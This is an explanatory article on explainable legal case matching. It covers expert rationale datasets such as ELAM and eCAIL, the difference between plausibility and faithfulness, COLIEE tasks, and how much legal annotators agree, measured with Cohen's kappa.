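# Explainable legal case matching: judging a model's explanations against expert rationales

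## What is legal case matching, and what is a rationale?

Legal case matching is the task of deciding whether two court cases are alike in the respects that matter to law. Judges and lawyers do this by reading the cases, and researchers also train computer programs to do it. These programs take in the text of two cases and return a label, usually "match", "partial match" or "mismatch". An explainable matcher also gives grounds for its label, either passages from the two texts or a few sentences of its own. Much of the research on explainable matching is about how to test whether those grounds are legally sound and whether the label depended on them, since one can be true without the other.

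Two legal cases can be described in similar words and still not match in law. *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chinese criminal law. In one case, police find methamphetamine and ketamine in a safe in the defendant's rented house. In another, they find two guns and ammunition in a safe in a rented house. Language models score the two descriptions as similar because they share much of their wording. Experts label the pair a mismatch because possessing drugs falls under Article 348 of the Criminal Law and possessing guns under Article 128. The first case does match one in which officers seize methamphetamine from the front compartment of an electric bicycle, although the descriptions are worded quite differently. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) notes that legal experts look at the elements that constitute the crime, not at dates or place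 names.

### Matching, retrieval and outcome classification

Case retrieval takes one case, the query, and searches a pool of others for relevant ones. A retrieval program typically scores every candidate and returns those with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues treat matching as a step inside retrieval and write both as a function of two texts, F(X, Y). The function outputs a continuous score in retrieval and one of a few labels in matching, for instance 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match.

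That difference is small in principle, but the data can make it larger. Retrieval researchers often use citations as their correct answers. *Cassette* (2026) defines a relevant case as an earlier one that the query case cites, and *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), which describes an entry to a legal text processing contest, looks for the "noticed" cases that support a given decision. A citation is evidence that a judge found the earlier case useful, but it does not show how the two cases are alike, which an explanation of a match must do.

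In outcome classification, the program reads the facts of a single case and predicts what the court decided, for example whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) found a violation of a right. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) study this task in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*.

Matching cases can have different outcomes. *ReaKase-8B* (2025), a paper on a retrieval system, describes two Canadian cases about people who said they had acted under coercion. Both cases apply the same legal test, whether the coercion reached the threshold of imminent peril, but they end differently. A lawyer preparing an argument about duress would want to read the earlier case whatever its outcome, perhaps especially if the duress plea failed, because it helps to show what kind of coercion meets the test.

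### Why courts compare cases

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, earlier decisions are a source of law, so a court has to know which of them apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes arguments from precedent, in which a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from arguments from analogy, in which it does so because they are similar. One of the main philosophical problems of the subject is how to decide when two cases count as "the same" or "similar", and anyone who writes the labels for a matching program has to take some position on it.

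In civil-law countries the written code comes first. In *Legal Reasoning*, Eisenberg quotes an account of French law in which precedents never bind a court, but notes that judges in some code countries use a line of precedents to supply a rule that the code omits or fill out one that it leaves very general. Past cases also matter for consistency. Xu and colleagues write that people who did the same illegal thing should come under the same law, and should receive roughly the same punishment if the degree of illegality is similar.

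China has turned that aim into a procedure. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued rules on searching for similar cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a judge must search when someone proposes to send the case to a judges' meeting or to the court's adjudication committee, when the principles for deciding it are unclear or not yet uniform, or when a court president or division head demands it. The judge works through four tiers and may stop at the first that yields a similar case:

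1. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes
2. that court's other model cases and its judgments
3. reference cases and judgments from the provincial high court
4. judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court

In November 2021, China's Supreme People's Court widened the range of cases that call for a search for similar cases, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

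Article 1 of the 2020 rules defines a similar case as one already in force that resembles the pending case in its basic facts, its disputed points, questions of how to apply the law, "etc." (等). The Chinese text, reproduced in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), has neither an "and" nor an "or" in this list, and its wording does not specify how many of these must match. The Library of Congress uses "or" in its English summary, which would make a single kind of resemblance enough. Xu and colleagues, however, describe an official guideline under which judges assess relevance by the applicable law, the central dispute and the essential facts. A pair that shares a legal question but differs in its facts may or may not be "similar" under the rules, and a label such as "partial match" is useful for such pairs.

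How much weight a similar case carries depends on its tier. Judges may choose whether to consider most similar cases, but Guiding Cases carry a stronger instruction, *canzhao*, which the Library of Congress translates as "refer to" and Lu Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, as "consult and follow". Lu Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and found that even Guiding Cases do not bind courts in practice. References to Guiding Cases peaked in 2020, when they appeared in 2,215 cases, or about one in every 13,000 that Chinese courts resolved. Judges rely on Guiding Cases without citing them many times more often.

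Since 2024 judges have also had to search a new national database of edited cases, according to Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. Several judges told Finder that it held too few cases in any one area for a proper comparison, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts. The database had more than 5,300 entries by 2026, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). In March 2026 China Daily's *Feedback from NPC deputies help top court upgrade case database* (2026) reported that one deputy to the national legislature wanted AI-powered filtering and semantic understanding added to the database's search system.

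Under the 2020 rules, if a party submits a Guiding Case to support its argument, the court must state in the reasoning of its judgment whether it referred to that case, and why. A program that outputs only "match" or "mismatch" gives the judge no reasons to include. To check the label, the judge would also have to read both texts in full, and case documents in the COLIEE contest are typically 4,000 to 10,000 words long.

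### Two forged identity cards

*Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced ELAM, a dataset of 5,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Legal experts labelled each pair, marked the sentences relevant to the label and wrote down their reasons. One pair concerns two men identified only as Ruan and Zhou.

Ruan and several others planned to cross the border illegally, and Ruan used Facebook to find people who would help. He also forged a residential identity card with others. The defence argued that he had not taken part in a joint crime, but the court disagreed because he had contacted other people and had them help him across. In the other case, Zhou obtained a forged identity card by giving photos and personal details to someone who made and sold false documents, and he used the card to find a job. Both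 men confessed. The experts labelled the two cases "partially matched".

| | Ruan | Zhou | Speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Guilty of forging identity documents, with others | Guilty of forging identity documents | for a match |
| Confession | Confessed; ground for leniency | Confessed; ground for leniency | for a match |
| Border crossing | Joint crime of smuggling across the border | Nothing comparable | against |
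| Disputed point | Whether he took part in a joint crime | None | against |

A lawyer arguing that the cases match would start with the forgery, because it puts both men under the same offence. The confessions are weaker evidence of a match. Defendants confess in all sorts of cases, so a shared confession is little help in deciding what crime someone committed, though it does matter for the sentence. The experts still linked the confession passages. A lawyer arguing against a match would point to the border crossing, and then to the argument over joint crime. A judgment in which nobody raised that issue is not much use to a later court deciding whether a defendant took part in a joint crime.

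### Rationales, and two standards for judging them

A *rationale* is a passage of the input text offered as the reason for a label. The sentence in which the court finds Zhou guilty of forging identity documents is a rationale for the partial match.

A *written explanation* gives reasons in new words instead of pointing to words already in the cases. For this pair, the experts wrote that both cases involve forged identity cards, that Ruan's also involves the border, and that Zhou's has no disputed point. Some models also generate explanations like this.

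A *gold-standard rationale* is one that people, usually legal experts, have marked and that researchers use as the reference for scoring a model's rationales. For Ruan and Zhou, it includes the passages on forgery and confession, along with the experts' links between them. The word "gold" may be slightly too strong, since another lawyer could reasonably have left out the confessions.

*Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with human reasons or convinces a competent reader. A program that highlights the two findings of forgery, rather than the defendants' surnames, offers a plausible ground for the partial match. Yu and colleagues measure plausibility by comparing explanations with the experts' annotations, which is narrower than asking whether a lawyer is convinced. A program that did not highlight the confessions would score lower on their measure but might convince a practising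 lawyer just as well.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. The highlighted findings of forgery are faithful only if the label "partially matched" depended on them and not on, say, the lengths of the two documents.

An explanation can be entirely plausible without being at all faithful. Suppose a program compares two burglary judgments, answers "match", and highlights in each the sentence in which the defendant breaks into an occupied house at night. Any criminal lawyer would accept those sentences as grounds for a match. But in most of the matching pairs in the program's training data, both judgments came from the same court, and the program has learned to answer "match" whenever the same court's name appears at the top of both documents. A separate component chooses the highlights by looking for sentences like the ones experts tend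 to mark. If every mention of the break-ins is deleted from both texts, the answer is still "match". If the mentions are restored and the court's name is changed in one text, the answer becomes "mismatch". The highlighted sentences are therefore good legal reasons that had no influence on the answer. Trusting them would do a judge no harm with these two burglaries, but it would when the program also answered "match" for a burglary and a tax fraud from the same court.

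Few datasets contain expert rationales for pairs of cases, so much of the evidence on whether such highlights can be trusted comes from outcome classification. This evidence is relevant to case matching because in both tasks a program reads long legal texts, and passages from them are presented as reasons for its output. The programs are also often similar (Yu and colleagues and Namazov and colleagues both use versions of the language model BERT). In both tasks, researchers can test whether the passages agree with lawyers' reasons and whether the output depended on them. Namazov and colleagues found that the passages presented as reasons for the models' predictions of violations differed substantially from legal experts' reasons, despite strong faithfulness scores. Since this problem occurs with one text and a yes-or-no question, it is unlikely to disappear with two texts and three possible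 labels.

Good results are harder to carry over from outcome classification to case matching, because a match is a relation between two texts. Zhou's forgery conviction is a reason for a match only because Ruan has one too. If the other case were a burglary, the same sentence would be a reason against a match. In outcome classification, a passage bears only on its own case. The labels also differ, since the court's decision is on record, whereas the label of an ELAM pair is an annotator's judgement about two cases. Deleting a passage has a different effect too. Removing the finding of forgery from Zhou's case turns the unchanged finding in Ruan's case from a similarity into a difference.

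## What does a gold-standard rationale for a pair of cases contain?

To understand why two cases match, a reader needs to see the relevant passages highlighted in each judgment and to know which passage in one corresponds to which passage in the other. For every pair, the experts who annotated ELAM therefore recorded a label for each sentence, links between the two cases, a match label and a written explanation. According to Yu and colleagues, ELAM was the first matching dataset to have all four.

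### Where the pairs come from

Yu and colleagues began with 8,955 judgments from Faxin, a Chinese legal database. All concern offences that Chinese criminal law groups as obstructing public order, a broad category that covers both Ruan's border crossing and Zhou's forged identity card. Each judgment came with tags such as the law applied, the court and the year. The researchers drew 1,250 judgments at random as queries and collected candidates that shared tags with each one. They dropped any query with fewer than ten candidates and ended up with 5,000 pairs. They also removed the tags and replaced some identifying details with placeholders.

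Choosing pairs this way makes the mismatched pairs fairly hard to recognize. ELAM contains no burglaries paired with tax frauds, so a program cannot do well just by telling very different crimes apart. But the tags included the court's name, so some pairs may have been chosen partly because the same court decided both cases.

### Labelling Ruan and Zhou

Each expert received a random set of pairs and first gave every sentence one of four labels. The scheme follows LeCaRD, an earlier dataset for Chinese case retrieval.

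- **Key circumstance:** for example, Ruan and the others plan to cross the border.
- **Constitutive element of crime:** the court finds that Zhou forged an identity card.
- **Focus of dispute:** the court answers the defence's argument that Ruan took no part in a joint crime.
- **Not a rationale:** everything else.

Zhou's judgment has eight sentences, and four of them are rationales. One is a key circumstance, about how he got the card, and the other three are constitutive elements. Ruan's judgment has 16 sentences, of which nine or ten are rationales. (The published list has 17 labels for the 16 sentences, so one must be a slip.)

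The experts seem to have used "constitutive element" loosely. *JUREX-4E* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory in which a crime has four elements: the subject (who did it), the object (the protected interest harmed), the subjective aspect (the state of mind) and the objective aspect (the act and its results). A confession is none of these, since someone who forges a card and never confesses has still committed forgery. Yet the experts gave this label to both men's confessions and to a sentence about Zhou's probation. In this pair, the label means something closer to "what the court concluded" about guilt or punishment. A program that learns from such labels may not learn what the elements of a crime are.

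After the sentence labels come the alignments. Yu and colleagues write them as a grid with a row for each sentence of one case and a column for each sentence of the other. The entry for sentence *m* of the first case and sentence *n* of the second is

- a(m, n) = 1 if the two sentences have the same rationale label and similar meanings
- a(m, n) = 0 if their labels differ

The definition does not cover two sentences with the same label but different meanings, though such a pair presumably gets a 0 too. The grid for Ruan and Zhou has 16 × 8 = 128 entries, and only two are 1. One links the findings of forgery and the other links the confessions. These linked sentences are the pro rationales, and every other rationale in the two judgments is a con rationale.

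The experts then chose the match label, "partially matched", and explained it in their own words, based on the rationales they had marked. They covered the disputed point, the offences and the facts, but not the confessions, which make up half of the links. They also pointed out that the facts of both cases involve forged identity cards, although they had linked none of Ruan's key circumstances to Zhou's. A model that highlighted the confessions would therefore match the experts' links but not their explanation, so anyone who scores a model against "the expert rationale" in ELAM has to choose between the two.

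Yu and colleagues do not mention having two experts label the same pair, and they give no figure for how often experts chose the same labels. Their reported agreement of 0.95 is between two people who judged whether model-generated explanations meant the same as the reference explanations, so it is not evidence that another lawyer would have marked the same sentences.

### Three quarters of a judgment

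The average case in ELAM has 16.29 sentences. Experts marked 12.10 of these, or about 74%, as rationales: 4.80 key circumstances, 6.00 constitutive elements and 1.30 focuses of dispute. A program that marked every sentence would find all of the experts' rationales, and about three quarters of the sentences it marked would be right.

The sentence labels cover about three quarters of both judgments, which is too much text to explain a match. They are more useful for sorting a judgment into facts, conclusions and disputes. The alignments are more informative for explaining a match because they are much more selective. On average, only 26% of a case's rationales, or about three sentences, are pro rationales.

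The links are also harder to trust. Yu and colleagues describe labels of this kind as expensive, sparse and usually biased, with many true correspondences left unmarked. The forged cards in the facts of Ruan's and Zhou's cases may be one of these unmarked correspondences. When a model links two sentences that the experts did not, the model may be wrong, or the experts may have missed the link.

### Is an unaligned sentence a reason to distinguish the cases?

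A lawyer distinguishes an earlier case by pointing to a difference between it and the present one and arguing that the earlier decision should therefore not be followed. The con rationales in ELAM look like a list of such differences. The list for Ruan and Zhou is partly right, since it includes the border crossing and the argument about joint crime.

But the sentence about Zhou's probation is also unaligned, and it is irrelevant to which crime he committed. The sentence about how he obtained his forged card is unaligned too, though if anything it makes his case more like Ruan's. An unaligned sentence can mark a difference that matters, a difference that doesn't, or a link the annotator overlooked.

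Another problem is that alignment, as defined, can never link sentences with different labels. Suppose one judgment mentions a forgery only in its account of the facts, and another mentions one only in its ruling. An expert would probably label one sentence a key circumstance and the other a constitutive element. The forgery the cases share would then count against a match.

Aligned sentences can also contain good grounds for distinguishing the cases. For example, two judgments might each convict someone of possessing methamphetamine, 12 grams in one case and 300 in the other. The findings have the same label and nearly the same meaning, so an expert could reasonably link them as a reason for a match. But a lawyer defending the person with 12 grams would use the difference in amounts to distinguish the cases.

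An unaligned fact can even strengthen the comparison. If a court jailed someone for forging one card, a prosecutor can cite that decision against someone who forged fifty. The other forty-nine cards have no counterpart in the earlier case, but they make it more persuasive. Whether a difference helps or hurts depends on what someone is using the earlier case to argue, which an ELAM pair doesn't specify.

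American judges often show whether a cited case supports or contradicts their argument by using conventional signals such as "see" or "but see". Gupta, Rice and O'Connor (2025), in *δ-Stance*, used millions of these citations to build a dataset that pairs legal arguments with case summaries and labels whether each case strengthens or weakens the argument, and by how much. A label that a case weakens an argument is closer to distinguishing than a missing link is, but the signal applies to the whole cited case and doesn't identify the fact that makes the difference.

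### eCAIL, where a rule supplies the labels

Yu and colleagues made a second dataset, eCAIL, without asking experts to compare any cases. They took judgments about private lending from the 2021 round of the Challenge of AI in Law (CAIL), a Chinese contest. (One of the eight tasks in the 2022 round was "interpretable similar case matching", according to Tsinghua University's *Technological evaluation*.) Some sentences in these judgments already had tags about the loan. The researchers treated every tagged sentence as a rationale, and they counted tagged sentences as pro rationales if their tags were identical and as con rationales if not. They then computed the match label from the number of tags that the two cases share:

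- more than 10: match
- from 1 to 10: partial match
- none: mismatch

For the explanation, they joined together all the tags in the two cases. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe these explanations as joined-up rationale sentences.)

| | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Crimes against public order | Private lending |
| Pairs | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Sentences per case | 16.29 | 124.10 |
| Rationales per case | 12.10 | 12.00 |
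| Rationales as a share of sentences | 74% | 10% |
| Pro rationales as a share of rationales | 26% | 35% |
| Source of the match label | An expert's judgement | A count of shared tags |
| Source of the explanation | An expert's own words | The tags, joined together |

"Gold" in eCAIL means that the labels follow the rule. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, and anyone can check the result. The rationales also fully account for the label, because the label is a count of their tags. In ELAM, by contrast, an expert might have called a pair a match for a reason that isn't in the annotations.

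The rule gives every tag the same weight. Suppose two lenders sue over unpaid loans and their cases share eleven tags, but one lender sued after the legal time limit had passed. These cases match under the rule, but a lawyer whose client also sued late would find the case that was brought in time useless despite the shared tags. A program that does well on eCAIL has learned to recognise the tags and, in effect, count them, but it may still be unable to tell which loan disputes are legally alike.

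Yu and colleagues call the tags constitutive elements of crime, a term that also fits poorly because a dispute over a private loan is normally a civil matter.

In their 2025 experiments, Xu and colleagues used both datasets but took only the match labels from them. They gave their program only the description of the facts from each ELAM case. Many of the experts' rationales, including the two findings of forgery, come from the court's conclusions, which the program did not see, so the ELAM annotations could not have served as a complete reference for it.

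### Paragraphs that support a later decision

A judge who relies on an earlier case has already compared it with the current one, and researchers can use the result as a reference. Task 2 of the COLIEE contest does this with cases mostly from the Federal Court of Canada. The program receives a fragment of a new decision and the full text of an earlier case the judge relied on. It must find the paragraph or paragraphs of the earlier case that entail the new decision, meaning that the decision follows from them.

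Goebel, Kano and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Overview of Benchmark Datasets and Methods for the Legal Information Extraction/Entailment Competition*. The new case is about someone who arrived in Canada with 491 other people aboard the ship MV Sun Sea, and the decision depends on the person still being a security risk. The earlier case has 39 paragraphs, and the paragraph that supports the decision is number 27. The first paragraph discusses previous decisions to detain someone, and the last contains the court's order. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* that several paragraphs may discuss related legal concepts without directly supporting the decision.

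This kind of reference is far more selective than ELAM's. The 2024 test set had 100 decisions and 3,651 candidate paragraphs, of which 147 (about 4%) were correct answers, according to Goebel and colleagues' counts. Each correct paragraph must also support a particular decision.

But it contains no con rationales, and the program marks nothing in the facts of the new case. Every pair comes from a case that a judge chose to rely on, so there are no mismatches to explain. Useful cases that the judge did not cite are missing. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka, in *法的判例検索における書誌結合を用いた評価指標の提案* (a proposal for a new evaluation measure), report that participants in COLIEE's retrieval task have raised this last point, and propose giving some credit for cases that cite one of the correct answers, because a lawyer who reads them would be led to it.

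The number of correct paragraphs per decision has also changed a good deal from year to year. In 2023, 86 of the 100 test decisions had exactly one, and the average was 1.2. In 2026, the average was 2.94, and 95% of the decisions had more than one (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026, *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing*).

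Alshehri and colleagues tuned their entry on older data, in which 80% of decisions had a single answer, and prompted their language models to pick one paragraph. One of their systems had an F1 score of 0.764 on the older data but only 0.338 on the 2026 test. F1 combines the share of chosen paragraphs that are correct with the share of correct paragraphs that are chosen, and a perfect score is 1. After the contest, they changed the prompt to allow several paragraphs, and the same system scored 0.549, above the best official entry's 0.490.

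So a large part of the low score came from a wrong assumption about how many paragraphs the reference would contain, and had little to do with understanding law. The task definition did not change. Goebel and colleagues do not explain who selects the answer paragraphs or how that person decides where to stop, so it is hard to know whether the later cases contain more support or the selection standard became looser.

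### The arguments a judge accepted

Researchers can also take the reference rationale from a judge's reasoning within a single case. COLIEE has a pilot task on Japanese tort cases, in which one party claims the other is liable for wronging them. Satoh (2026), in *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation*, describes part of the task as "rationale extraction for accepted arguments". The program takes the undisputed facts and both sides' arguments, and predicts whether the judge found a tort and which arguments the judge accepted. The task classifies outcomes and doesn't link one case to another.

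This reference is valuable because it comes from the person who decided the case. It is also plentiful, with 6,508 cases in the 2025 training set. But a judge can accept an argument that did not affect the outcome. For example, a judge may accept that the defendant apologised and still find him liable.

Which arguments a judge accepted may also reveal little beyond who won. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* adjusts its program's predictions with a simple rule. If the program predicts that the judge accepted at least twice as many of one party's arguments as the judge rejected, the rule changes the predicted rejections to acceptances. It does the reverse for a party whose arguments are mostly predicted to be rejected. The paper uses a factor of two because that worked best on its validation data. If a party's arguments tend to succeed or fail together, a program can get many of these "rationales" right by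 guessing the winner, without working out why any particular argument succeeded.

### Explanations in an expert's own words

A written explanation can include information that highlighted sentences cannot, such as the absence of a disputed point in Zhou's case, which no sentence in the judgment shows. It can also give the rule that makes a fact important, or the reason one difference outweighs several similarities.

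Outside ELAM, the written explanations that researchers use as references mostly concern single cases. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), for example, uses two Indian datasets for classifying whether an appeal succeeded. The PredEx test set has 3,044 appeals with expert explanations, and ILDC_expert, the expert-annotated part of the Indian Legal Documents Corpus, has 56.

Scoring a model against such explanations is hard because two lawyers can give the same reason in different words, or different reasons that are both sound. Nair and Anish had their program write under fixed headings, such as the legal issues and the applicable law. The results differed so much from the experts' explanations in form and detail that the researchers considered automatic comparison less reliable. Instead, they asked three practising advocates to rate 100 of the program's explanations for clarity, usefulness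 and how well each connected the facts to the predicted outcome.

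## Why is it hard to get good rationales from legal experts?

Two lawyers who read the same case often highlight different passages as the reasons for its outcome. ELAM does not measure this disagreement, so the best evidence comes from outcome classification, where two human rights specialists marked the same 40 cases. They agreed only weakly, and the clearest cause was that the task left out information they needed.

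### Cohen's kappa

Counting how often two experts agree is misleading, because people who mark sentences at random also agree quite often. Suppose two experts read a judgment of ten sentences, and each marks four as rationales, with two in common. They agree on six sentences, the two they both marked and the four they both left unmarked. If each had marked four sentences at random, they would have agreed on 5.2 on average.

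| | Second expert marks it | Second expert leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| First expert marks it | 2 | 2 |
| First expert leaves it | 2 | 4 |

They agree on six sentences, the two that both marked and the four that both left, so their raw agreement is 0.60. If each had picked four sentences at random, the chance of both marking a given sentence would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance of both leaving it would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the experts' improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

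κ = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

These experts share two sentences, and two people marking sentences at random would share 1.6 on average, so kappa is low. If the experts had shared three, kappa would be 0.58. In a short text, one sentence can change kappa a lot.

### Two lawyers and forty human rights cases

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) introduced RaVE, a dataset of rationales for ECtHR cases. (This is a different Xu from the one whose matching experiments used ELAM.) One of the two annotators was a former case lawyer at the Court, and the other was a law professor who had been a trainee there. They used ten pilot cases to refine the guidelines and then marked 40 more. The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words in 40 paragraphs.

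Applicants to the ECtHR allege that a state violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Court typically examines only those articles. The 40 cases contain 76 pairs of a case and an allegedly violated article. For each pair, the lawyers read the facts, predicted whether the Court had found a violation, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. They also noted whether they already knew the case.

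Kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from -0.03 to 0.56. It was below 0.2 for 25 pairs, between 0.2 and 0.4 for 38, and above 0.4 for 13.

The first lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per pair, and the second 373. For a case and highlights of average length, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that both lawyers highlighted about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked words at random. Their raw agreement would be about 80%, mostly because both left most of the text unmarked. The researchers also counted very common words such as "the" as unmarked, even inside a highlight. This adds some automatic agreement, so 0.24 may slightly overstate how much the lawyers agreed.

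Kappa can also fail to reflect agreement. For three pairs, neither lawyer found anything relevant in the facts, so they agreed completely, but the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Kappa can also be low when lawyers have the same reason in mind but mark different amounts of text. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to mark one example of a repeated event, unless the repetition itself was legally decisive. If a case describes eight postponed hearings, one lawyer might mark all eight and the other only the first, although both think the delay violated the applicant's rights.

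This kind of disagreement would probably be worse in case matching, because lawyers would have to agree on both ends of each alignment. By the rough figures above, the second lawyer highlighted about a third of the words that the first did. If that rate applied independently to each end, the second lawyer would choose both ends of only about one in ten of the first lawyer's alignments. The real figure should be higher, since a lawyer who thinks a forgery matters in one case will probably look for a forgery in the other.

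### Where the disagreement came from

Xu and colleagues divided the possible sources of disagreement into those in the data and those in the annotator. With the lawyers' help, they chose measurable proxies for several of these sources and compared the mean kappa of pairs with and without each proxy.

| Possible source | What the researchers measured | Kappa without it | Kappa with it |
|---|---|---|---|
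| The law allows several readings | The Court's judges split their votes | 0.218 | 0.344 |
| The law allows several readings | The Court listed the case as a "key case" | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| Missing information about the allegation | The Court's database omitted the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 |
| Missing information about the allegation | The allegation concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.260 | 0.150 |
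| Personal judgement | The lawyers predicted different outcomes | 0.225 | 0.341 |
| Personal judgement | Only one lawyer knew the case | 0.239 | 0.260 |

The researchers also treated unclear writing as a possible source of disagreement and measured it by paragraph count. Agreement fell as the number of paragraphs rose (a correlation of -0.27). The lawyers had complained about excessive detail and repeated descriptions of the same events. The taxonomy also includes careless marking, limits of the annotation software, and changes over time in the annotator or the case law, but the researchers did not test these.

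The largest difference concerns allegations missing from HUDOC, the Court's public database. According to the lawyers, HUDOC mainly records the principal allegation and leaves out subsidiary ones. The researchers had restored the missing allegations by hand, so the lawyers saw them, but nothing showed which allegation was the main one. The lawyers said this substantially affected how they read a case.

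Article 6 raises a similar problem because it has many parts, and the lawyers knew only that the allegation concerned Article 6. A lawyer who thinks the complaint is about delay will mark the dates of adjourned hearings, while one who thinks it is about a biased judge will mark different passages. Better instructions could remove much of this disagreement without anyone changing their mind about the law.

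Surprisingly, the lawyers agreed more on cases where the judges had split, although a split suggests a difficult case. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled by the time the lawyers read these cases. That is possible, but the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023, which left little time for it. Perhaps judges who split often agree about which facts matter but disagree about what follows from them.

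The researchers give much the same explanation for the other surprising result, that the lawyers' highlights agreed more when their predictions differed, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this happened. It defines the variable as 1 when both lawyers made the *same* prediction, while its discussion assumes the opposite. If the definition is right, the two figures in the table should change places, and lawyers who predicted the same outcome tended to highlight the same facts, as one would expect. Either the definition or the interpretation is wrong, so the result is not much use as evidence.

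The evidence about missing allegations (p = 0.000008) is much stronger than most of the rest. The results for Article 6, the number of paragraphs and the predictions have p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, which is weak support because there are seven tests and many of the 76 pairs come from the same cases.

### Choices that shape the rationales

How researchers set up the task also affects which passages experts mark. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) used quite a different setup from RaVE. Its task was to predict which articles the applicant alleged had been violated, which is easier than predicting what the Court decided. The 2026 study by Namazov and colleagues used a third setup for the lawyer who supplied its human rationales.

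| | Chalkidis and colleagues | RaVE | Namazov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting allegations | Outcome classification | Outcome classification |
| Cases marked | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Experts marking each case | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit of text | Paragraph | Word | Passage of any length |
| What the expert knew besides the facts | Nothing about the allegations | The alleged articles | The article, and that the Court found a violation |
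| Articles | Marked together | Marked separately | One per case |

How much legal experts appear to agree on a rationale depends on the unit of text they mark. Chalkidis and colleagues chose whole paragraphs because each paragraph in an ECtHR judgment states a fact concisely, at a level of detail that suits legal reasoning. A paragraph is also easy to read as an explanation. But large units make agreement look better. If one lawyer marks the first sentence of a long paragraph and another marks the last, they agree fully by paragraph and not at all by word. Comparing words can make agreement look worse, since lawyers who have the same fact in mind may start and stop their highlights in different places.

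The rule for counting a match also matters. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) describes a project in which law students marked parts of EU regulations, such as exceptions and obligations. After an arbiter's corrections, agreement on exceptions was 0.89 if one student's passage only had to lie inside another's. It was 0.72 if the passages had to start and end in nearly the same places. (These scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but can handle more than two annotators.)

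An expert who knows that the Court found a violation can look for what went wrong and may pass over facts that favour the state. The resulting rationales fit the official label, but they don't show what a lawyer would have thought important before the decision.

An expert who has to work out an applicant's allegations from the facts may give good reasons for a wrong answer. The expert in the 2021 study did this task well, with an F1 score of 92.3%, but in a few cases he chose articles on torture or liberty that the facts may have suggested but the applicant had not raised. He explained that applicants' lawyers often drop allegations they can't prove, for example when someone has no documents to show that he was tortured.

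The RaVE lawyers made their own predictions and marked the text that supported them, so they didn't have to defend outcomes they disagreed with. But if a lawyer predicted wrongly, the reference rationale contains reasons for the wrong outcome, and a model that predicts correctly may get a poor score for highlighting better reasons.

An expert can mark the relevant facts for each legal article separately or for all articles together. Suppose an applicant complains that police beat him and that his trial took nine years. If the expert marks the facts for both complaints together, a model that predicts an unfair trial can get credit for highlighting the beating. Marking each article separately prevents this, but it takes longer and requires the expert to decide which facts belong to which complaint.

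Researchers can also make the task easier by choosing which articles to include. In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues used only cases of moderate length about four articles whose interpretation depends more on the facts. One of the four was Article 6, on which the RaVE lawyers agreed less. Chalkidis and colleagues had only one expert, so they could not measure agreement.

As Xu and colleagues point out, two annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons, so they could disagree about the law even when kappa is high. They suggest asking annotators to explain their reasons in their own words, though this takes more work.

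In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had annotators work from a structured model of the elements that decide a case. Unlike highlighting text, this ties each annotation to a legal element, but annotators have difficulty recording reasons that the model's designers did not foresee.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Lawyers may also be unable to say exactly why two cases seem alike. *Co-Matching* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that matching depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people can use but struggle to describe. If so, lawyers who write an explanation may be partly reconstructing a judgement they made in some other way. Highlighting is easier, because a lawyer can recognise an important sentence without explaining why it matters.

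Their case-matching system therefore lets both a lawyer and a model choose the key sentences, but only the model compares the two cases. The system combines the two choices with Bayes' rule. For each possible label of a sentence, it multiplies the model's probability for that label by how often lawyers make this lawyer's choice when the label is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

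For example, suppose the model gives a sentence a 90% chance of being important, but the lawyer leaves it unmarked. If lawyers overlook 10% of important sentences and never mark an unimportant one, the combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The lawyer's choice lowers the probability a lot, but the model's confidence keeps it high enough that the sentence isn't ruled out. In practice nobody knows the lawyers' error rates, so the system estimates them from past choices on similar sentences.

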